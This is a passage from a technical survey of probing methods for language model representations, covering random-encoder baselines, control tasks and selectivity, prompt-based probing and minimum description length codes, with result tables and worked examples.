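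| Supertags | 100% | 85.4 | 93.1 | 71.6 |
| Supertags | 10% | 77.0 | 90.1 | 68.3 |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.0 | 83.9 | 62.3 |

With all the data, the untrained encoder was only 3.2 points behind the best trained one on parts of speech. With 1% of the sentences, or about 400, it fell 20 points behind and did worse than the most-frequent-tag baseline. The trained encoder lost about 2 points.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that a random network's vectors make neighbouring words easy to identify, so a probe with enough examples can memorise which word combinations go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to name a neighbouring word from a single vector. The probes did better with vectors from the untrained encoders than with vectors from any of the trained ones. The trained encoders' advantage in tagging therefore can't come from making neighbouring words easier to identify, which is good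 evidence that training had organised their vectors in a grammatically useful way.

In the original edge probing study, Tenney and colleagues compared ELMo with a random encoder and credited just over 70% of ELMo's gain from context to its trained weights. They trained the probes on the full training sets. With fewer examples, the share credited to the trained weights would probably have been larger.

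### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang left the encoder alone and changed the labels. Their control task for part-of-speech tagging starts from a list of every word type, meaning every distinct word, in the corpus. Each type $v$ gets a tag $C(v)$, drawn at random but with the same frequencies as the real tags. They then relabel the training and test sentences so that every occurrence of a word carries its type's tag:

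$$f_{\text{control}}(x_1, \dots, x_T) = (C(x_1), \dots, C(x_T))$$

If "play" is randomly assigned the adjective tag, it keeps that tag in every sentence, whether it is really a noun or a verb. No encoder can have learned these labels, because they didn't exist when it was trained. A probe can score well only by recognising the word in the vector and remembering its label.

Dependency heads need a different design because the real task is to point to the word that a given word depends on, so the possible answers change with the length of the sentence. Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three behaviours: always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. If "Maria" is assigned "first", the correct answer for "Maria" in "Disney hired Maria" is "Disney". The probe has to memorise each word type's behaviour and also tell from the vectors which word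 comes first or last, so the task doesn't test memory alone.

The same kind of probe trains separately on the real task and on the control, and selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{linguistic}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

### Which probes were selective

Hewitt and Liang tested their probes on the first contextual layer of ELMo. The simplest probe was linear for tagging and bilinear for predicting heads, meaning that it multiplied the two words' vectors together through a learned matrix. The other probes were MLPs with one or two hidden layers. By default, the hidden layers had 1,000 units and training used no dropout (randomly switching off values). The "tuned" rows show settings that Hewitt and Liang picked by hand for their selectivity.

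| Probe | Setting | Tags | Control | Selectivity | Heads | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | Default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Linear or bilinear | Dropout 0.4 | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Linear or bilinear | Tuned | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | Default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
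| MLP, one hidden layer | Dropout 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | Tuned | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | Default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | Dropout 0.4 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | Tuned | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

The paper's text gives the bilinear probe's default selectivity as 16.7, but according to its own table that is the figure with dropout.

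On tagging, the MLP was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe but learned the random tags far better, so its small advantage could easily come from its greater ability to memorise. On heads, the MLP with one hidden layer did slightly better on random attachments than on real ones. ELMo could still contain grammar, because the control can be the easier task when its labels depend only on the word and real heads depend on the sentence.

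The most effective constraint on the tagging MLPs was a very small hidden layer. Reducing it from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also worked at the right strength, especially for head prediction. Training on fewer sentences made tagging probes more selective, but it lowered accuracy too much on head prediction. Early stopping made little difference to tagging but helped the MLPs with head prediction.

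Dropout was the most popular way to restrain a probe at the time, but it didn't reliably help MLPs, and on tagging it slightly raised their control accuracy. It helped simpler probes more. For predicting heads, the bilinear probe with dropout had the highest selectivity in the table, even compared with the tuned probes. The original edge probe has a hidden layer of 256 units, and Hewitt and Liang considered a few hundred units more than necessary. Dropout alone is therefore weak evidence that an edge probe hasn't memorised much.

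Selective and unselective probes also made different mistakes. The MLP was better at telling nouns from adjectives in phrases like "rental equipment". But it often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the annotators had marked it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP detected separate signs of a plural and of a name and combined them into the plural proper noun category by itself.

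### Does selectivity change the ranking of layers?

Several studies had found that ELMo's first contextual layer was better than its second for tagging. Hewitt and Liang compared the two layers with each other and with an untrained LSTM running on ELMo's context-free word vectors. These results are for linear probes that predict tags and bilinear probes that predict heads, and the control accuracies can be calculated from the other two figures.

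| Vectors | Tags | Control | Selectivity | Heads | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 79.9 | 84.2 | −4.3 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.7 | 83.0 | 6.7 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 84.5 | 78.3 | 6.2 |

A probe on the second layer is 0.6 points less accurate on tags than one on the first, but 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that a word's identity is a strong clue to its tag and is easier to extract from the first layer, which is closer to the word vectors. The second-layer probe gets less help from this clue, so more of its score may reflect grammatical information.

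They say that the second layer was more selective with every probe on both tasks, but with the bilinear probe it was slightly less selective (6.2 against 6.7). Even for tags, the result doesn't establish that the second layer represents parts of speech better, because the reversal comes entirely from a 6.0-point drop in the control score. A layer that lost word identities but kept the same grammatical information would become more selective without representing grammar any better.

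### A control task for pairs of spans

Neither of these control tasks fits semantic roles, where the label belongs to a pair of phrases. The obvious extension is to draw a random role for each pair of word types. Let $w(s)$ be the main word of span $s$. For every pair of words $(u, v)$ that occurs as a predicate and its argument, draw a role $C(u, v)$ with the frequencies of the real roles, and label each edge with

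$$L_{\text{control}} = \{\, C(w(s^{(1)}),\, w(s^{(2)})) \,\}$$

If the control task randomly assigns A1 to the pair "pushed" and "Mary", then Mary is A1 in both "John pushed Mary" and "Mary pushed John", even though her real role changes.

The trouble is that pairs of words recur much less often than single words. Even a perfect memory can't supply the label of a pair that never occurred in training. If a share $p$ of the test edges have pairs that did occur, and guessing is right for a share $q$ of the others, the best possible control accuracy is

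$$\text{ceiling} = p + (1 - p)\,q$$

Suppose that the most common role makes up a third of all edges, so $q$ is 0.33, and that a probe with a perfect memory labels 90% of the real roles correctly. If 97% of the test pairs had occurred in training, the ceiling would be 98% and the probe's selectivity would be −8. If only 20% had occurred in training, the ceiling would be 47% and its selectivity would be 43. The probe can memorise equally well in both cases, so a high selectivity does not show that a probe is less able to memorise.

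One remedy is to score both tasks only on test edges whose pairs occurred in training. The ceiling is then 100%, but these edges mostly contain common words and aren't typical of the data.

Another option is to give each argument a random role regardless of the verb, so that "Mary" is always A1. Most words in the test data also occur in the training data, so the ceiling is high again. But the probe can ignore the verb, so the control no longer tests whether it can memorise that "ice cream" is the thing eaten when the verb is "eat". This kind of shortcut matters most for roles. A compromise would give every word a random number from 0 to $K-1$ and determine the role by adding the verb's and argument's numbers modulo $K$. The probe would need both words, and it could in principle handle new pairs of familiar words. However, a low score might only mean that the sum was hard to learn.

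Researchers have published several controls of this type. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) assigned a random label to each pair of word types as the control for a task about the smallest phrase containing two given words. It points out that this control is inherently harder than one for single words because there are more pairs than words. Selectivity therefore can't be compared between the two kinds of task.

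The problem is most extreme in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026). The paper tracks 12 properties during the training of two language models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and uses selectivity to measure how easily a linear probe can extract each one. Some of the properties are statistics of word sequences, such as how predictable a token is from the one before it. For these, the control assigns a random value to each pair or triple of tokens, and no pair or triple appears in both the training and test sets, so memorising the values cannot help the probe on the test set. The score is $R^2$, the share of the variation that the probe explains, which is zero for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. Subtracting a control score that is near zero or negative can hardly lower the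 real score and may raise it, so selectivity gives no information here about how much the probe could memorise.

Control tasks are also harder to design for longer spans. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built a tagging control for six languages, including Swahili and Igbo. For named entities, they wrote that it was "not obvious" how to extend the design to spans of several words, so they compared each model with a randomly re-initialised copy instead. One could assign a random label to each complete name or to its main word. Using complete names would lower the highest accuracy a probe could reach on the control, because many names in new text would not have appeared in training. Using main words would give "Bank of England" and "river bank" the same label.

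### Must a good probe be bad at memorising?

Hewitt and Liang say that a good probe should do well on the linguistic task and badly on the control task. Ray Choudhury and Kalra give this as one of their reasons for using a simple probe in edge probing tests. But selectivity is the difference between the two scores, so a probe that memorises better can still be more selective if it improves even more on the linguistic task.

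This happened in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (2023), in which a probe predicts the probability that a span forms a phrase. The control assigns each pair of words a random number between 0 and 1 as the target for the span they mark off. A network with 16 hidden units did better on this control than a linear probe did. It also did much better on the real task, so its selectivity was higher. Rejecting the network because it could memorize random targets would have meant using the linear probe, which missed real structure.

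The control score also shows only what a probe can do with random labels, not what it did with the real ones. When the vectors make a simple rule available, a probe may learn that rule without using its capacity to memorise. When Hewitt and Liang cut the number of training sentences, tagging probes kept most of their accuracy on the real task but lost more on the control task, which suggests that they needed fewer examples to learn the real task than to memorise. Accuracy also doesn't measure how hard a result was to achieve, which codelength takes into account.

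Conversely, a small linear probe may be unable to memorise thousands of words but able to learn one general rule from the annotation. If the vectors preserve enough of the sentence, the probe can apply this rule whether or not the encoder had learned it. Poor performance on random labels rules out memorising words as the main explanation for a high score, but the probe could still have learned the rule from the annotation.

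### Probing with prompts

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tried to probe without a separate classifier. They turned five edge probing tasks into prompts for GPT-2, a left-to-right model with 117 million parameters. Each prompt contains the sentence, then the span or spans again, with markers between them, and GPT-2 must predict a special token that stands for the correct label. The vectors for the new tokens are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the vectors of a prefix, a series of artificial tokens in front of the prompt. The prefix has 200 positions for single-span tasks and 20 for span-pair tasks.

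They compared this method with an MLP probe and a linear probe on GPT-2, and repeated the comparison on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The figures are accuracies.

| Task | Trained: prompt | Trained: MLP | Trained: linear | Random: prompt | Random: MLP | Random: linear | Most frequent label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 94.3 | 94.0 | 89.6 | 13.1 | 47.9 | 38.8 | 12.6 |
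| Constituents | 86.7 | 82.1 | 71.3 | 36.0 | 45.2 | 42.7 | 35.7 |
| Named entities | 93.8 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 15.9 | 35.9 | 29.8 | 15.9 |
| Semantic roles | 85.5 | 84.1 | 77.4 | 33.4 | 53.1 | 48.0 | 33.4 |
| Coreference | 90.5 | 87.1 | 81.2 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 |

On the trained model, prompting was the most accurate method for every task. On the random model, it did little more than pick the most frequent label, while both ordinary probes learned a fair amount on every task except coreference. Li and colleagues conclude that prompting learns much less by itself and that GPT-2 does encode these properties.

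However, the comparison on the trained model isn't quite equal. The prompt repeats the phrase after the whole sentence, so GPT-2 has context from both sides of the phrase, while the ordinary probes use left-to-right vectors that contain no information about the words after it. This may explain some of the prompt's advantage on constituents and entities.

In the control task, Li and colleagues assigned a random tag to each distinct word. Surprisingly, prompting learned 74.48% of these tags, more than either ordinary probe.

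| Method | Trained: tags | Trained: control | Selectivity | Random: tags | Random: control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

The method that had seemed to learn the least was the worst of the three by selectivity. Li and colleagues blame the control task. Its score fell on the random model for all three methods, to 7.66% for prompting, but a score that depended only on the probe should stay the same whichever vectors the probe receives.

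They are right that the control score depends on the vectors as well as the probe. A probe can't attach a label to "play" unless it can recognise "play" in the vector, and some vectors make that much easier than others. For example, the same kind of linear probe learned 71% of the random tags from ELMo's first layer and 65% from its second. But GPT-2 can't have learned the random labels in pretraining. It can supply the word's identity, and the probe must learn which label goes with that word from its own training examples. The 74.48% is therefore evidence that a prefix can learn a lot of new material when it works through a trained network.

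The random model's results don't contradict this, since they show that a prefix learns little when it has to work through a random network. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that a prefix acts like a set of small modules inside the model's layers and fails when those layers produce noise. They also acknowledge that the method still has parameters to train and learns the most frequent label. In the usual form of this technique, a prefix supplies two vectors per position at every layer, which for 200 positions in GPT-2 would be about 3.7 million trainable numbers. That is several times the size of an ordinary edge probe, so the paper's term "model-free" is misleading.

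Prompting and the MLP also gave different results for where information is located. Li and colleagues searched for the 96 of GPT-2's 144 attention heads that mattered most for each task and averaged their depths. With prompting, semantic roles came first, followed by coreference, constituents, entities and parts of speech. The MLP's layer weights gave an order much closer to the classical pipeline, from parts of speech to coreference.

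They then removed the 96 heads and measured how much worse GPT-2 became at predicting text. Its loss rose from 3.42 to between 7.04 (semantic roles) and 7.64 (entities). Removing 96 random heads raised it to 6.94, so only a small part of the increase is specific to any property. Loss didn't rise most for the properties with the highest probe accuracy.

### Control tasks in current work

Li and Subramani studied 25 models, using random labels assigned by word type as controls. Selectivity was high for inflection but close to zero for lemmas at every depth, even where probes were highly accurate. They conclude that the high accuracy in early layers comes mostly from surface correlations.

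The control task makes this conclusion doubtful. It assigns a random label to each word form, but the word form also almost completely determines the lemma, since "walked" nearly always belongs to "walk". Both tasks therefore require the probe to recognise a form and recall its label, so it should score similarly on both even if the model represents every word perfectly. A selectivity near zero means that the probe did no better on lemmas than on arbitrary labels, which can't show that information about word identity was missing. A better test would be whether a probe trained on "walk" and "walks" can identify the lemma of "walked", which it has never seen.

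Li and Subramani also found that linear probes were generally more selective than MLPs, although the MLPs were slightly more accurate on lemmas. So Hewitt and Liang's advice to compare a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on a control task is still useful for current models.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) uses carefully designed controls on a probe that doesn't classify words. Mehrafarin and Konstas took the vectors that a model computes while it writes out its reasoning, copied each one into a second run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately, and recorded whether it now answered correctly. They then trained a linear probe to predict this outcome from the vector. The probe's AUROC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen successful vector above an unsuccessful one, so chance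 is 0.5. Over 25 tasks, it averaged 0.836 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by estimating the position. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls to test for this. In the origin control, all the vectors at a given position shared one random label, which a probe could learn only by recognising the position. In the within-position control, they shuffled the real labels among the vectors at each position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any link between a label and the particular question.

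| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Selectivity | Within-position control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.552 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

The within-position control is the more informative of the two because it measures how well a probe could do using only position. Selectivity against it was positive for all 50 combinations of model and task, which is strong evidence that the probes detect something besides position. They might still be detecting something fairly simple, such as whether the model has just written a number. Neither control tests for this.

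### Does high selectivity show that a property is really encoded?

Barez and colleagues state in their survey that high selectivity shows that "the representation genuinely encodes the target property". Whether high selectivity shows this depends first on how researchers choose the control task's random labels. They say that a control task assigns random labels to inputs, but don't mention that all occurrences of a word must share a label.

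*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) drew a new label for every token in its control, so a probe could carry nothing over from training to test data. The paper explains that such a control stays at chance by construction and doesn't measure the probe's capacity. Between two points in one of its models, accuracy rose by 26.71 percentage points and selectivity by 26.70. Selectivity here is accuracy minus a constant, so it adds no evidence about what the probe learned.

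Selectivity is more informative when labels are fixed by word type, but the survey's statement is still too strong. The linear probe on Hewitt and Liang's untrained LSTM had a tagging selectivity of 20.6, although that network had learned nothing about context. Its word vectors came from the trained ELMo and surely contain information about parts of speech, so the representation did encode something, but the layer under study hadn't learned it. Selectivity can also be high because word identity is hard to extract, or because most of the test pairs are new.

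Small selectivity values can come from label frequencies alone. Prompting had a selectivity of 5.48 on the random GPT-2, which can't encode English grammar. The most common real tag covered 12.58% of the test words and the most common control tag covered 6.58%, so always guessing the most common tag would give a selectivity of 6.00.

Barez and colleagues warn elsewhere in the survey that a probe may detect features that only correlate with a property. A word-type control deals with just one such feature, the word's identity. A semantic role probe could also learn from the annotation that the phrase before the verb usually names the one who acts. Random labels don't follow this rule, so the probe could be highly selective and still label Maria as the one hiring in "Maria was hired by Disney".

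## Is the effort to reach a score a better measure than the score?

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one needs far more labelled examples or parameters than the other. Zhang and Bowman exposed this difference by cutting the training data, and Hewitt and Liang by shrinking the probe. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that counts both the probe's errors and the effort needed to reach its score, so that researchers wouldn't have to tune the amount of data or the probe's size by hand.

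### Sending labels to someone who has the vectors

Suppose Alice has an encoder's vectors and the correct labels, while Bob has only the vectors. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the vectors, she can send the pattern and then a few more bits for the exceptions. The total number of bits she sends is the codelength.

Alice could also ignore the vectors and number the $K$ possible labels. This is the uniform code, and for $n$ examples it costs

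$$L_{\text{unif}} = n \log_2 K$$

The semantic role task has 598,983 training edges and 66 labels, so the uniform code takes about 3.6 million bits, or 6 per edge.

If Bob had a trained probe, Alice could use short codes for the labels that the probe considers likely. The best possible code spends $-\log_2 p$ bits on a label with probability $p$, which gives a total of

$$L_p = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

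where $x_i$ is the vector and $y_i$ the label. A label costs 0.15 bits if the probe gave it a probability of 0.9, 1 bit at 0.5 and 3.32 bits at 0.1. This sum is also the cross-entropy loss that training minimises, so training a probe amounts to learning to compress the labels.

Bob doesn't have the probe, so the length of Alice's message has to include the bits needed to send it. If those bits weren't counted, Alice could train an enormous probe that had memorised every label and then send almost nothing else.

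### Two ways to pay for the probe

The semantic role probe on BERT-base has about 543,000 parameters. Sending its raw weights at 32 bits each would take 17.4 million bits, nearly five times as many as sending the labels without any probe.

The variational code reduces this cost by sending each weight only as precisely as necessary. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior $\alpha$, a probability distribution over the weights. Training then produces a second distribution $\beta$, which is narrow for weights that have to be exact and wide for the others. The codelength is

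$$L_{\text{var}} = \text{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\left[ L_{p_\theta} \right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $L_{p_\theta}$ is the cost of the labels, as defined above, for a probe with those weights. The first term is the cost of the probe, and the second is the cost of the labels averaged over $\beta$. Take a single weight whose prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the weight has to be 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, it costs 3.3 bits. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it costs 1.2 bits. A weight that the probe doesn't need can keep its prior distribution, and costs nothing. Voita and Titov used a prior that favours removing whole units, so training also shrinks the probe.

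The online code, also called the prequential code, never sends any weights. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design, its random starting weights and the training procedure. Alice sends a first block of labels with the uniform code. Both of them train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels:

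$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{S} L_{p_{b-1}}(B_b)$$

Here $t_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, $S$ is the number of blocks, and $L_{p_{b-1}}(B_b)$ is the number of bits needed to encode the labels in block $b$ using a probe trained on all the earlier blocks. A probe that learns quickly saves bits on all the later blocks. Voita and Titov made the first block 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the amount at each step. Half of the labels are therefore in the last block, so the probe's final quality still strongly affects the total number of bits.

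### An online code worked by hand

A hypothetical dataset has eight edges between a verb and a phrase, each labelled A0 (the one acting) or A1 (the thing affected). The phrases are "Maria" (A0), "the ball" (A1), "John" (A0) and "the cake" (A1), then the same four with other verbs. The A0 phrases all come before the verb and the A1 phrases after it. One encoder's vectors record only whether the phrase comes before or after the verb, while another's record only which phrase it is.

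The probe only counts how often each label occurs with each vector. If a vector has appeared $m$ times in its training data, $c$ of them with a given label, the probe gives that label a probability of $(c+1)/(m+2)$. Alice sends two labels, then two more, then four.

| Edges | Probe trained on | Position vectors: probability of correct label | Bits | Phrase vectors: probability of correct label | Bits |
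|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Nothing | 1/2 | 2.00 | 1/2 | 2.00 |
| 3–4 | 1–2 | 2/3 | 1.17 | 1/2 | 2.00 |
| 5–8 | 1–4 | 3/4 | 1.66 | 2/3 | 2.34 |
| **Total** | | | **4.83** | | **6.34** |

The uniform code is 8 bits long. Both probes label the last four edges with perfect accuracy, but the code is shorter with the position vectors because one rule covers every phrase. With the phrase vectors, the probe has to be trained on each phrase before it can label it.

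A short code doesn't mean that the rule is right, since this one still fails on passive sentences.

Voita and Titov also split the length of the online code into bits for the labels and bits for the probe. They count the loss of a probe trained on all the data as bits for the labels, and the remainder as bits for the probe. In the example, the remainder is 2.73 bits for the position vectors and 3.02 for the phrase vectors. The split is loose, because every bit that Alice sent encoded a label. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave it a firmer basis by proving that the expected remainder is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, provided that the network fits its training labels almost perfectly. A small or heavily restrained probe may not meet that condition.

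### Random labels have long codes

Voita and Titov first tested the measure on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control, which gives each word type a fixed random tag. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and no dropout, a setting with low selectivity. Layer 0 is ELMo's context-free word layer, and codelengths are in thousands of bits (kbits).

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: tags | Accuracy: control | Variational: tags | Variational: control | Online: tags | Online: control |
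|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

On the word layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, which sometimes depend on context. But encoding the random tags took 302 kbits, compared with 173 for the real ones, because they required a larger probe. After training had removed unneeded units, the variational probe's hidden layers had 214 and 137 units for the random tags and 33 and 49 for the real ones.

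The result also held when the probe changed. On the word layer, the control had higher accuracy than the real tags in eight of ten combinations of probe depth and width, but it had the longer code in all ten. Among the contextual layers, layer 1 had higher accuracy than layer 2 with one random seed (97.48 against 97.31) and lower accuracy with another (97.38 against 97.48). Codelength ranked them the same way with all five seeds. The stability was mainly in the ranking and the codes for real tags. The control's online code on the word layer ranged from 275 to 438 kbits, depending on the probe.

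This is a good check of the measure, but we learn little about ELMo from it. Bob can't guess the random tag of a word he hasn't seen, so Alice has to send the tag for each word type at least once, which makes the control's code long with any encoder.

### Trained and random encoders on the edge probing suite

Comparing encoders is more informative. Voita and Titov ran seven edge probing tasks on ELMo and on a copy with random weights above the word layer, the kind of random encoder Tenney and colleagues had used. The next table gives their results for layer 1. They report accuracy and use a softmax over the labels, so their scores aren't comparable with the F1 scores from 2019.

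| Task | Accuracy: trained | Accuracy: random | Variational: trained | Variational: random | Online: trained | Online: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.8 | 95.7 | 209 | 273 | 192 | 294 |
| Constituents | 86.4 | 77.6 | 603 | 877 | 570 | 1,081 |
| Dependencies | 94.0 | 90.3 | 80 | 103 | 74 | 106 |
| Named entities | 95.0 | 93.5 | 27 | 34 | 27 | 35 |
| Semantic roles | 91.9 | 84.4 | 228 | 306 | 212 | 365 |
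| Coreference | 92.9 | 90.7 | 50.3 | 54.5 | 51 | 65 |
| Relations | 75.2 | 69.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 8.8 | 11.8 |

The trained encoder has the shorter code on every task. For named entities, a gap of 1.5 points in accuracy corresponds to an online code that is 30% longer for the random encoder. For semantic roles, the random encoder's online code is 72% longer, at about 0.62 bits per edge compared with 0.36. (Ray Choudhury and Kalra argue that ordinary accuracy separates trained from random encoders too, once the test data has been cleaned.)

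The share of context's benefit that comes from ELMo's training depends heavily on the measure. For semantic roles, the last column shows the share of ELMo's improvement over the word layer that the random encoder doesn't achieve.

| Measure | Word layer | Random layer 1 | Trained layer 1 | Share due to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 | 69% |
| Variational code (kbits) | 411 | 306 | 228 | 43% |
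| Online code (kbits) | 381 | 365 | 212 | 91% |

A probable reason is that the random encoder carries context in a scrambled form that takes many examples to decode. The online code includes the bits needed to encode all the early blocks, when the probe has seen few examples. The variational probe trains on the whole dataset from the start, and its code adds bits only for the probe's weights, a number that is similar for both encoders. Its hidden layers shrank to 48 and 140 units on the trained layer and to 55 and 148 on the random one. "Effort" can thus mean examples or parameters, and the two lead to different estimates of how much ELMo learned.

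### Coreference, where the codes disagree

Coreference has two possible labels, so the uniform code uses one bit for each of the 207,830 training pairs, or 207.8 kbits in total. (Judging by their compression ratios, Voita and Titov count 1,024 bits to the kbit, so the total is 203.0 in their units.) The online code is 51 kbits with trained layer 1 and 65 kbits with random layer 1.

Much of the saving relative to the uniform code is unrelated to either encoder, because it comes from the fact that most pairs don't corefer. If 78% of pairs are negative, as in the test data that Li, Cotterell and Sachan used, a code based only on this share would need about 153 kbits. The comparison between encoders is therefore more meaningful than the fourfold compression that Voita and Titov report.

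| Vectors | Accuracy: standard probe | Accuracy: variational probe | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word layer | 89.9 | 88.9 | 57.4 | 60 |
| Trained layer 1 | 92.9 | 91.6 | 50.3 | 51 |
| Random layer 1 | 90.7 | 90.4 | 54.5 | 65 |
| Trained layer 2 | 92.2 | 90.3 | 56.8 | 55 |
| Random layer 2 | 90.4 | 90.5 | 54.3 | 65 |

For layer 2, the variational code is shorter with random weights (54.3) than with trained ones (56.8), but the online code is much shorter with trained weights (55) than with random ones (65). The two codes also give opposite results on whether random context helps, since the random layers do better than the word layer on the variational code and worse on the online code.

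Voita and Titov say that the two codes give results that agree. They mostly agree in direction, since the trained encoder does better under both codes in 13 of 14 comparisons across seven tasks and two layers. But the paper states that layer 2 is worse for all tasks, while the codes give different answers about which trained layer is better for named entities and relations. They can also differ widely on the size of a gap.

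The accuracies suggest what went wrong on coreference. On trained layer 2, the standard probe was right 92.2% of the time and the variational probe only 90.3%, so the variational probe failed to find something that was there to be found. Its codelength can be written as

$$L_{\text{var}} = -\log_2 p(y \mid x) + \text{KL}(\beta \,\|\, p(\theta \mid x, y))$$

The first term depends on the evidence, $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of the labels averaged over all the weights that the prior allows. The second is the number of extra bits needed because $\beta$ doesn't match the ideal distribution over weights, and it may differ between two encoders. A difference of 2.5 kbits could come entirely from this term. Agreement between the codes is therefore reassuring, but it has to be checked for each task, and a small gap between encoders in one code is weak evidence about either encoder.

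### What else the codelength depends on

In the invented dataset, the code length depends on the order of the examples. If Alice sends "Maria" and "John" first, the probe on the position vectors has not been trained on any phrases after the verb when it reaches "the ball" and "the cake". The code is then 5.66 bits long instead of 4.83, with the same edges and the same probe. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) observed in *On the data requirements of probing* that early blocks can even take more bits than they would with the uniform code, especially if their labels are unbalanced, because a poorly trained probe can assign high probability to the wrong label.

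The variational code has a similar problem with the prior. Zhu and colleagues found that with a uniform prior, the variational probe usually gave every example the same label. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object that a researcher can always choose a prior that makes a favoured probe look simple.

Choosing a probe design adds little to the code length. If Alice and Bob agree on a list of 100 designs, Alice can try them all and tell Bob which one to use using an extra 6.6 bits ($\log_2 100$), in a total of thousands. But they still have to agree on the list, and a list that suits one encoder better than another will bias the comparison.

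Dataset size can reverse a ranking of representations. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) measured online code lengths for ELMo's layers on part-of-speech tagging. With 461 examples, the word layer had the shortest code (885, compared with 1,009 for layer 1 and 1,018 for layer 2). With 474,838 examples, it had the longest (92,403, compared with 52,649 for layer 1 and 65,469 for layer 2). Word vectors let a probe learn the easy cases quickly, but the probe then stops improving.

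Whitney and colleagues proposed fixing a target loss $\varepsilon$ and counting only the loss above it:

$$\text{SDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \left[ L(i) - \varepsilon \right]_+$$

$L(i)$ is the expected loss after training on $i$ examples, and the brackets replace negative values with zero. Once the probe reaches the target loss, further data adds nothing to the total. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this surplus description length was 2,765 for layer 1 and 7,070 for layer 2. The probe on the word layer never reached the target, so the method could only give a lower bound of 40,883. With 461 examples, it gave only lower bounds for all three layers, correctly indicating that there was too little data to choose between them. The drawback is that someone has to decide what loss counts as solving the task.

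### Keeping accuracy and complexity apart

Codelength combines a probe's errors and its complexity into one number. Pimentel and colleagues prefer to plot accuracy against complexity for many probes and keep those for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. These probes form the Pareto frontier, and the area under it, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarises how good a representation is across all levels of complexity.

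Pimentel and colleagues measure the complexity of linear probes partly by the nuclear norm, which is roughly the size of the probe's weight matrix. On this measure, two much simpler representations predicted parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish better than BERT did at every level of complexity. One was fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, and the other was one-hot vectors, which initially record only a word's identity. Pimentel and colleagues blame the task. Looking up each word's label in a dictionary built from the training data got 86% of English parts of speech right, and a similar lookup got 68% of dependency labels right.

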